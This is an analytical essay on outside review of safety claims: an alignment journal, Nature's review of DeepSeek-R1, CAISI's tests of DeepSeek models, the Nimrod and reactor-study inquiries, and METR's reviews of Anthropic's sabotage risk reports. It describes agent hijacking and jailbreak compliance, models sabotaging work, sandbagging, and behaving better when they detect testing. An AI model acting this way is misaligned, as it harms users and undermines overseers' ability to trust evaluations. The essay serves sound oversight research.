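- attacks on AI systems and defences against them
- reports of what researchers found inside a model
- surveys, position papers and research agendas

The paper about a monitoring tool that catches 95% of deception attempts would probably fail at this stage, even if that figure were accurate. The journal is also unlikely to review AI governance work for now. Most of the evidence in a company's safety case is of the kinds on this list, so the journal is unlikely to become a place to check safety cases.

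Authors must post a preprint before submitting, but the editors make exceptions for types of paper that the usual archive doesn't allow. This should help authors affected by arXiv's rule on position papers.

In 2026 the journal announced eight senior editors and seven advisers and began inviting selected authors to submit. It planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal is too new for anyone to measure how well its reviewers catch errors.

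### Could the reviewers share a blind spot?

People who volunteer to review for an alignment journal probably think that alignment is a serious problem. They may be good at finding faulty steps in an argument but still fail to question a premise that nearly everyone in the field accepts. Carlsmith worried about this in his own circle of friends. Open Philanthropy's reviewers disagreed a great deal, partly because they included sceptics such as Thorstad. A journal editor who needs three willing experts by a deadline might not search as widely.

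The founders hope to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields and to let any researcher volunteer to review a particular paper. Editors would normally invite at most one reviewer suggested by a paper's authors. The founders argue that volunteers are probably less biased than reviewers suggested this way. This is plausible, but volunteers still choose themselves, and a philosopher who finds the whole subject misguided has little reason to sign up. The payments might help, since the founders expect them to attract experts who doubt that the journal is worth their time.

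The journal's funding raises a second doubt. Its first-year funding comes mainly from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both back work on AI risk. The founders have said that the risk of bias from accepting AI companies' money outweighs the benefit, though they would consider personal gifts from the companies' employees. The boards already have some links to AI companies through Benjamin Van Roy, a senior editor who leads a team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Tsimerman, an adviser who works on safety at OpenAI. The senior editors, not the funders, decide which papers to accept, and an adviser can hear complaints against the editors. But a journal that concluded that AI risk was minor would have trouble raising money from these funders, even if they never interfered with a paper.

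The journal's hardest question may be how to handle philosophical work. One commenter argued that the key questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take speculative work whose ideas are not yet clear even to the author. The founders took the argument seriously and said a journal that excludes the work that matters would be pointless. But they need a good editor in a field to review it well, and they feared that even a slight reputation for lacking rigor could hurt a new journal in a contested field. The journal's scope now includes moral philosophy and decision theory, though a paper still has to make a precise claim.

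That requirement keeps out arguments too vague to test, but it could also favour papers whose precise claims are not the disputed ones. The power-seeking theorem is extremely precise, and its proof was never the main problem. Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty is much less precise, and Thorstad and Kokotajlo differ on it by a factor of 750.

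## DeepSeek-R1 in Nature: what journal reviewers got from a model developer

The Alignment Journal plans to turn away papers that mainly report how an AI model performs on tests, so a company that wants a review of claims about its own model has to go elsewhere. Most companies don't seek review and instead publish their own "technical report" or "system card" for each new model. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, also published its own report when it released its model R1 in January 2025, but it then submitted the paper to Nature.

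R1 is a large language model designed for maths and coding problems that take several steps. DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers needed to run the model, so anyone can download it. DeepSeek submitted its paper on R1 to Nature on February 14, and eight reviewers commented on it over several rounds, according to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). A typical conference paper has about three reviewers. Nature published the paper on September 17. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

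Readers can also see the reviewers' reports and DeepSeek's replies. DeepSeek must have agreed to this, because it submitted the paper before June 16, 2025, when Nature began publishing these files automatically for new submissions (Nature, 2025).

### What DeepSeek added

In an editorial titled "Bring us your LLMs", Nature accused AI developers of "marking their own homework" by choosing benchmarks that make their models look good, and of publishing too little about risks. The reviewers got DeepSeek to give more detail about its benchmarks and its model's risks.

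Their concern about benchmarks was contamination. If a model has seen the test questions in its training data, it can repeat the answers, and a high score shows only that it has a good memory. DeepSeek explained how it had tried to prevent this. The supplement to the paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), also gives results from recent maths competitions, which the model is less likely to have seen. (It also includes the sentence "We did the data contamination in pre-training", presumably meaning decontamination. Nature publishes supplements unedited, and apparently nobody caught the slip.)

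The supplement has an 11-page safety report with five parts:

- the system DeepSeek uses to screen conversations for risk
- results on standard safety benchmarks
- results on DeepSeek's own safety benchmark, by type of risk
- safety in different languages
- resistance to jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering requests it would normally refuse

Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) calls DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on its models' safety risks. In that research, DeepSeek reported the unflattering finding that open models like its own are especially easy to jailbreak.

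DeepSeek also toned down language that made R1 sound human and described the kinds of data it had used for training. In the supplement, it disclosed for the first time that training R1 had cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model R1 was built on.

Another question was whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The media had reported in January that OpenAI researchers suspected this, which would have been a cheap way to improve R1. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek acknowledges in the supplement that some web pages used to train the base model contained many answers from those models.

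The reviewers could not check this denial against the training data, which DeepSeek did not publish. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure it was true. Other labs' attempts to replicate the work mostly persuaded him, because they suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without copying. Those labs could start months before Nature published the paper, because DeepSeek had released the model and a preprint in January.

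Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a university project that rates AI companies' openness, points out that even after these disclosures, DeepSeek hadn't made clear which data it collected itself and which came from existing public datasets. It gives the e-books as an example.

### What the acceptance covered

The paper's main claim is about a training method. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct answers, without showing the model how a person would solve the problems. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper, explains the process in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The model makes, say, 15 attempts at a problem. Training reinforces the correct ones, and if all 15 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base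 model that already gets some answers right.

Kambhampati praised DeepSeek for having "basically showed its hand", but he disagrees with part of its interpretation. R1 writes out what looks like a train of thought before answering. DeepSeek reports that phrases such as "aha moment" became more common during training, and takes this as a sign of self-reflection. Kambhampati objects that the reward depends only on the final answer, so if an attempt hits a dead end and then reaches the right answer, training rewards the dead end too. He therefore doubts that the text shows how the model solved the problem. He also thinks that a fixed set of questions can't show whether a model reasons or remembers, which limits how much DeepSeek's precautions against contamination can prove.

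Nature published the paper anyway. This seems reasonable, because the method can work even if DeepSeek is wrong about why it works. But for the same reason, acceptance is little evidence for DeepSeek's explanation.

The safety results are even further from the main claim. DeepSeek ran the tests itself, and the reviewers assessed its account of them. Since R1 was public, a reviewer could have tried a few jailbreaks, but journals don't require this.

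The paper could be accepted whether or not R1 was safe, because an honest report that a model is easy to jailbreak is as publishable as an honest report that it isn't. Acceptance is therefore almost no evidence that R1 is safe (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). It is better evidence that DeepSeek described its tests properly, because eight reviewers could ask about anything that looked odd. It is hard to say how much better, since reviewers miss many of the errors that researchers plant in papers to test them.

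Critics thought the reviewers should have asked for more. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* is a post about a commentary in another journal, *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. The commentary criticizes limited safety evaluations, opaque training data and hard-to-reproduce results.

### What the US government found by running the models

Thirteen days after the paper appeared, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own tests of DeepSeek's models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were private, which makes contamination much less likely.

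R1-0528, an updated version of R1 and DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. The original R1, which Nature's reviewers read about, was presumably no more secure.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking. An AI agent sorting someone's email might open a message containing hidden instructions to send the user's password to a stranger. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. NIST's summary doesn't include the underlying rates, so the difference could be between 0.5% and 6% or between 8% and 96%.

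DeepSeek's paper already disclosed the jailbreaking problem. CAISI added an independent measurement and a comparison with newer competing models, some of which didn't exist when DeepSeek submitted its paper. CAISI's results on agent hijacking added more, because none of the five parts of DeepSeek's safety report is devoted to agents. A reviewer could have noticed the omission and asked for a hijacking test, but DeepSeek would still have run it.

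The importance of the 94% figure depends on how people use the model. DeepSeek's system for screening conversations could block some requests that the model alone would answer. People who download the weights have to add their own screening, and by September 2025 they had downloaded R1 10.9 million times.

CAISI is not neutral either. The government had told it to evaluate Chinese models, and the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI itself was more careful, warning that the results were preliminary and that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations," according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Outsiders can repeat the tests that use public benchmarks, but not those that use private ones. Keeping benchmarks private guards against contamination but makes CAISI's work harder to check.

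Bias in the choice of tests is unlikely to explain the gap between 94% and 8% entirely, particularly since DeepSeek had admitted the weakness. But CAISI couldn't have learned from testing the models what R1 cost to train or how DeepSeek had tried to keep test questions out of the training data. Only DeepSeek had that information, and it answered the reviewers partly because it wanted to be published in Nature.

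### When every number is right

CAISI's later evaluation of another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, shows how a company can mislead readers without reporting a wrong number. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) instead finds it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. These are some of CAISI's scores:

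| Benchmark | Questions held out from developers? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | No | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly | 46% | 63% |

CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond, but their overall findings differed because they used different sets of benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its list in advance, so it couldn't pick tests after seeing the scores.

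V4 Pro was far behind on both benchmarks with held-out questions and on the hacking benchmark, whose challenges come from a university's hacking-practice platform. (CAISI estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks.) V4 Pro may be worse at the kinds of work these three benchmarks measure. Having memorised answers to the other benchmarks could also explain the gap on the held-out questions, but it would not so easily explain the gap on the hacking challenges, which were not held out.

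A journal reviewer who checked every figure in DeepSeek's report might have found no errors. A good reviewer would have asked why the report left out tests of hacking and abstract reasoning. But nobody outside CAISI could have asked for results on PortBench, because CAISI built that test and has not released it.

### Seven months is a long time for an AI model

Nature took 215 days from submission to publication, which is normal for a journal, though the reviewers presumably finished some weeks before the end. About halfway through, in May 2025, DeepSeek released R1-0528 (He, 2025). The Nature paper covers neither R1-0528 nor V3.1, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's best model by the end of September.

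An update can make a model safer or less safe, so a review of the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one. The explanation of the training method stays useful for much longer. Researchers were still building on the method when the paper came out, and Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

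The review also came too late to affect the release. If a reviewer had found a serious danger in R1 in the summer of 2025, DeepSeek could have fixed its online service and warned the public, but it couldn't have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

Reviewing a model before release would solve this problem, but it would put the developer at a serious competitive disadvantage. CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. An American company that held back a new model for a seven-month review would therefore lose most of that lead, while its American competitors would not have to wait.

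Nature's editors hoped that other developers would follow DeepSeek, and so did Sun and Tunstall. No other frontier developer appears to have since put the safety claims for a flagship model through journal review. DeepSeek itself presented V4 in a technical report. It may have already submitted a paper, or may still do so. A paper submitted in May 2026 and handled as quickly as R1's would not appear until December.

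DeepSeek also took less of a risk than most developers would, because it had already released the model's weights and described its method in a preprint, so answering reviewers' questions would reveal few secrets. A company that keeps its weights private would have to decide how much to tell eight outsiders, who couldn't try the model unless the company gave them access. Some outside review now happens without a journal. For example, the evaluation group METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

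Journals could also review safety tests instead of individual models. Reviewers might spend seven months on a hijacking test's design, and testers could then run the test on each new version in much less time, although attackers' methods would change in the meantime. CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its results on May 1. But those results cover only capability and cost, not jailbreaking or hijacking, the two areas in which CAISI had found DeepSeek's earlier models so weak.

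## Nimrod and the Reactor Safety Study: reviewing safety cases before AI

Nature's reviewers came too late to affect the release of R1. Military aviation and nuclear power have a longer history of outside checks on safety arguments than AI does. Two well-known examples of these checks failed, and official inquiries later explained why in detail.

### An aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, and an independent adviser had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

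In the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concludes that fuel met a hot-air duct, most likely after overflowing during refuelling. The manufacturers created this danger in three stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, extending the system in about 1979 and adding permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes pipes at 400 degrees in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

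Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturers' successor, had started work on the Nimrod's in 2001. The process went like this:

1. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished. It deliberately didn't tell its customer how many hazards remained, many of them with only a vague recommendation of further work.
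3. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, signed it off without reading any of them.
4. The ministry's team then did the third phase itself, which included rating the outstanding risks. It rated H73 "tolerable".

In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Everyone should then have re-examined H73, but nobody considered what the burst meant for the safety case.

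BAE Systems disputed part of this. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the company as saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". Most of the wreckage disappeared, so some doubt about the fuel leak is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse the safety case, because the company's own reports recorded the open hazards.

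### Why the independent check failed

QinetiQ never clarified its role. The ministry's team had also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case, so nobody clearly had the job of looking for its flaws. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting, and Haddon-Cave found that its representatives asked no intelligent questions there. Anyone could have discovered that 40% of the hazards were open by reading the reports.

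The adviser, QinetiQ, worked for the same ministry team that was the customer for the safety case and presumably wanted it finished. This gave QinetiQ an obvious reason not to cause trouble, though carelessness alone could explain most of what it did. Haddon-Cave calls its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

All three organisations also believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the aircraft had changed, it was getting older, and the RAF was using it more heavily. It had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to treat the leaks as normal. The crews and engineers who knew most about such problems had no part in writing the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

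QinetiQ would apparently have signed a bad safety case as readily as a good one, so its signature had a likelihood ratio of about 1. A reader who knew how QinetiQ had worked should have ignored the signature. People who didn't know this were worse off than if there had been no adviser, because they thought someone had checked the case.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

In 1957 a US government study estimated how bad a large reactor accident could be, but nobody then thought it possible to calculate how likely one was. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, attempted both in its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as the Rasmussen report after Norman Rasmussen, who led the work. The study estimated the risk from reactors in general rather than arguing that a particular plant was safe, so it wasn't quite a safety case. But people used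 it to argue that nuclear power was acceptable.

No commercial reactor core had ever melted. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years in total by 1978. That record makes a rate above one melt per 100 reactor-years unlikely, but it can't distinguish one in 1,000 from one in a million. The team had to calculate the rest, using two kinds of diagram:

- An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and follows the possible consequences forward.
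- A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to everything that could have caused it.

Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can keep the core cool. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years. Now suppose that one time in 1,000, a fire or a maintenance mistake has disabled both pumps together. The chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, so the core melts about 11 times as often. (All these numbers are invented.)

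Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is easy to leave out of a calculation, because each pump looks reliable when considered separately.

### What the Lewis group found

In 1977, after a long controversy over the study, the NRC set up a group of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis, made up of past critics, past defenders and people who had not been involved. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that its margin of error was far too narrow.

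The study's risk estimate had errors in both directions. Rasmussen's team had handled common-cause failures badly and may have missed some kinds of accident, which would make the estimate too low. But the team had also raised the estimate by using cautious assumptions borrowed from regulators and giving operators little credit for improvising in an emergency. The Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, thought the errors that raised the estimate mattered more. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the risk figures were probably pessimistic, and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four. The industry had an interest in that conclusion, but it is compatible with the finding of Lewis and his colleagues, who hadn't said whether the estimate was too high or too low.

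A careful reader could have found some of the errors with a calculator. The Reactor Safety Study stated that if radioactive strontium leaked through groundwater into a fairly small river, its level there would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues redid the calculation with the study's own numbers and got ten times the limit. The section on earthquakes used an incorrect method to calculate the chance of two safety systems failing together, and it left out a factor for the number of pairs of systems. With ten systems, there would be 45 pairs.

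The Reactor Safety Study also defended fault trees with a chart of 50 cases in which predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within a factor of four. It didn't mention that these were simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure rates depended on a single component, so the agreement is little evidence that the method works for a whole reactor.

Lewis and his colleagues were especially critical of the executive summary, by far the most widely read part. It was written for the public in what the group called "a generally soothing tone", with charts comparing deaths from reactor accidents to deaths from other causes, such as car crashes and hurricanes. The charts counted only early deaths, not later ones from cancer. Reviewers of the draft repeatedly asked for the label "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", but the study's staff didn't make the change.

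### How the first review went wrong

That request came from an earlier round of peer review. The study's staff had sent a draft to outside organisations, including the American Physical Society, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had criticised the safety of nuclear power. This review failed for several reasons.

The study had taken three years and millions of dollars, and the printed version was nearly a foot thick, with 11 appendices and no index. Reviewers had little time between the draft and the final version, and many finished after publication. They had great trouble tracing how the team had reached its numbers. Most people competent to check the study worked in the reactor industry, where the group thought there were "surely some inhibitions" about criticising it. The useful comments got lost among many that were really about whether nuclear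 power was a good idea.

The staff faced criticism from all sides and became defensive. One reviewer from a company that had written a critique counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and concluded that 34 remained in the final version.

Lewis and colleagues still considered peer review the best way to make such a complicated project credible. But they wrote that criticism and good responses to it don't ensure that work is right, only that it "conforms to the normal quality standards current in the trade". Calculating the risk of a meltdown was a new field, and its standards weren't very high yet.

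### What the group endorsed

The group found event trees and fault trees sound, called the study a substantial advance and urged the NRC to use the approach more widely where there was enough data. It trusted the study's ranking of accidents more than its estimates of how likely they were. The study team had found, for instance, that a check valve problem was the main contributor to core melt risk in one type of reactor, and operators of the affected reactors had since dealt with it. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience already showed.

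In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its support for parts of the Reactor Safety Study but supported extended use of the method in regulation (NRC, 1979). A letter from its chairman that month enclosed instructions to staff on how to act on the group's report (Hendrie, 1979).

The group had also complained that the NRC wasn't paying enough attention to human error and small leaks of cooling water, both of which the study had identified as important. Two months after the NRC's statement, a stuck valve let cooling water escape from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted. One accident can't show whether the study's probabilities were right, but this was the kind the group had wanted the NRC to study more.

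### Five conditions for a useful review

These cases suggest that a review adds assurance only if the reviewers are competent, see the evidence, have enough time and are independent of the people who made the claim. Someone must also be able to stop or change the decision if the reviewers find a problem.

| | QinetiQ on the Nimrod | Reviewers of the draft reactor study | Lewis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
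| Competence | Technical company, but a poorly briefed representative | Varied widely | Strong, but no specialist in human error |
| Access to evidence | Did not read the reports | Could not trace many calculations | Testimony and full cooperation from NRC staff, though the study was still hard to follow |
| Independence | Separate company, but reluctant to challenge anyone | Many experts worked in the industry | Appointed by the NRC, which did not try to influence them |
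| Time | Years while the case was being written, but accepted it after a few meetings | Too little | Over a year |
| Authority | Could refuse to sign | None | Could only advise, but the NRC acted on some of the advice |

A reviewer's formal independence is an imperfect guide to how critical the review will be. QinetiQ was a separate company and let everything through. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* points out that Haddon-Cave's inquiry had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence offices and borrowed some of the ministry's staff. Haddon-Cave still criticised individuals at the ministry and both companies. It is useful to know in advance who employs a reviewer, but a reader can learn more from whether the reviewer has ever told a client something it didn't want to hear.

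Independence can also conflict with competence and access. The people who know a system best usually built it, operate it or work for a company that sells it. Haddon-Cave deals with this by having different people write and oversee safety cases. He wants front-line crews and engineers to help write them, because they know what actually leaks, and he lists independence among the principles for oversight. None of the Lewis group's members specialized in human error, so the group consulted several outside specialists and admitted that nobody had reviewed that part of the study in depth.

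A reviewer's authority matters most when the other conditions hold. If QinetiQ had refused to sign, it might only have delayed a document, since the Nimrods were already flying, but it would have forced the ministry to look at the open hazards. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has much more authority. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR, and that a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case.

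Meeting all five conditions doesn't guarantee a good review. An independent expert with the full file, a free month and a veto may still be lazy, or may assume, like everyone else, that the aircraft is safe anyway. The NRC seems to have learned at least that it shouldn't leave review to chance. When the NRC published a draft of the study's successor in 1989, its commissioners asked for a peer review because the report's quality and credibility were "of critical importance".

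### Looking for reasons to say yes

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone who has to argue that an aircraft is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may not look as hard for evidence that it isn't.

The Nimrod fits this well. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the inquiry described the work as "archaeological", because it consisted of digging up old design documents to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe. A memo from inside the reactor study contains another example. A team member described two ways to handle the quality of construction at nuclear plants. The team could look only for data suggesting that quality control was adequate, or it could examine the defects that inspectors had found. He preferred the second, but even then he hoped to reach the finding that inspectors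 had caught all the major defects. (The memo is evidence of what the team considered, not of what it ended up doing.)

The format can make this worse because it has a natural place for reasons to agree but not for reasons to disagree. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with a claim such as "the system is safe" at the top and supporting claims and evidence underneath. Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams that were yards long, and warns that complexity gives false comfort. He also cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who thinks a safety case needs one person to develop it and another to challenge its assumptions, and that the skills to challenge it are too often missing.

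Auditors don't necessarily catch a weak safety case. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good.

One proposed remedy is to have a reviewer argue the opposite case, as Ord and colleagues recommended for particle colliders. For the Nimrod, this reviewer would have tried to describe how the aircraft might burn. There were fuel pipes near the hot duct, fuel could reach it, and nothing there would have put out a fire. An account based on these facts would have made the "tolerable" rating hard to defend.

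A determined critic can describe a disaster for any aircraft, even one that is safe enough to fly. Somebody has to judge which scenarios are realistic, and that person could share the assumptions of the people who wrote the safety case. But having to answer a specific scenario in writing makes it harder to sign the safety case without reading it.

### Are safety cases worth keeping?

Despite his findings, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the military keep them. He wanted them to be shorter, clearer, written in-house and renamed "risk cases". The new name was meant to remind people that they were managing risks, not proving that an aircraft was safe. This answers part of Leveson's objection, although someone who already believes an aircraft is safe could fill in a risk case just as carelessly.

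Defenders of safety cases also point to the weaknesses of the alternative, which is regulation by specific rules. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* explains that British safety law once consisted largely of such rules for each industry, which regulators wrote after accidents and couldn't keep up to date as technology changed. A safety case instead requires the operator, who knows the system best, to work out what could go wrong. This argument is strongest for new technology, where there are few accidents to learn from and the rules may not exist yet.

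The authority was set up after the Nimrod disaster, but its audits still found that people often didn't understand how to develop and use a safety case. Many safety cases were just stores of evidence, with no argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

It is hard to find out whether safety cases reduce accidents. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Any improvement in safety since then could be due to safety cases, but also to better equipment, more training or managers' fear of another Piper Alpha. Disasters that large are so rare that even a few decades without one would prove little, as the Nimrod's 30-year record showed. Inquiries usually begin after an accident, so they tend to miss the accidents that safety cases prevented, such as a fire avoided because someone writing the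 safety case noticed a dangerous pipe and had it moved.

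## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has let outsiders review its safety arguments without waiting for a disaster, whereas Haddon-Cave examined the Nimrod's safety case only after an aircraft had caught fire. Anthropic's main reviewer is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what the most advanced AI models can do.

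METR's list of posts, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion every time, but often did not agree with the argument for it.

### October 2025: the pilot report

Anthropic wrote its first risk report as practice for requirements that its own safety policy might later impose. The report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative, such as hiding a back door in computer code or deliberately doing bad safety research. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of a later catastrophe from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible.

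Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. A successful saboteur would need skill, secrecy and a motive, so the conclusion could hold even if one of these claims were false. Anthropic also examined nine specific ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe.

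According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from tests of the model's behaviour. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its verdict would depend on. It also asked about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report. Anthropic answered some questions in writing and others in calls, but its answers are not public, though the checklist is.

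METR agreed with Anthropic about all nine routes to catastrophe, but only "mostly" about secrecy and motives. Anthropic's tests relied partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could act on simple, "instinctual" bad motives without writing them out. METR considered this unlikely, and thought Opus 4 was too limited to do much damage anyway.

METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether a model would ever pretend to be less capable than it is. Anthropic argued that this would usually be a poor strategy, because people would then trust the model only with less important work. METR replied that a model might want to mislead researchers about how fast AI was improving and wait for a better chance.

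METR's review led Anthropic to change its report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. The staff of the Reactor Safety Study had responded to far less of the criticism they received.

Anthropic redacted a few technical details, mostly about how it trains its models, and marked each redaction so readers knew where material was missing. METR saw the redacted material and thought the redactions were reasonable. It said the only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. At METR's request, Anthropic told readers more about those redactions.

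### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

In its next report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was again "very low but not negligible". METR read an unredacted version from February 11 and published its review a month later. METR also had its own evidence, including an estimate of how long a software task the model could complete.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought several of the claims supporting it were weak without more experiments. It worried that Opus 4.6 could tell when people were testing it and might behave better as a result. METR also knew of some minor bad behaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, so it suspected they had missed more.

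METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. This record is reasonable evidence about the model's ability, because users who discovered a remarkable ability would probably publicize it. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying showed. Anthropic couldn't have had this evidence when it decided to release the model.

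Anthropic revised the report on March 3. METR reviewed both versions, published both reviews, and told readers to rely on the first. A journal normally publishes only the final version of a paper, so readers can't tell how good the argument was before reviewers helped fix it.

### May 2026: a true conclusion and an inadequate case

In February 2026 Anthropic also published a broader risk report, with a section on AI models that do research and development. A model that could replace whole teams of researchers might make years of progress in weapons or AI before anyone could react. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and any weaker Claude model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

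Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its own staff about using the model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* discusses a question about whether the model was a "drop-in L4", meaning that it could take over the job of an engineer or researcher at L4, a fairly junior grade.

METR thought the survey answers provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic's framing could have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. In a 2025 experiment, for example, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower.

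The coarse options matter because replacing a person is a high bar. An employee who thinks the model can do a tenth of a junior researcher's job and one who thinks it can do nine-tenths should both answer "no".

METR had a related objection to the whole argument, that AI could speed up research a lot without fully automating it. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI makes each of them three times as productive. This is like hiring 2,000 more people, yet every researcher could truthfully say in a survey that the model hasn't replaced anyone.

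Anthropic also miscounted. One person had left a question blank, and Anthropic's summary treated the blank as a "no".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people received a survey, 19 answered "no" and one didn't answer. Reporting that all 20 said "no" would be false, but the correct statement, that all 19 who answered said "no", is nearly as reassuring. The mistake matters more if the missing person was unsure because the model had come close to doing their job. If that person would have said "yes", the survey should have led to a conversation about what they had seen, because a single informed "yes" can be a useful early warning even when the average answer is reassuring.

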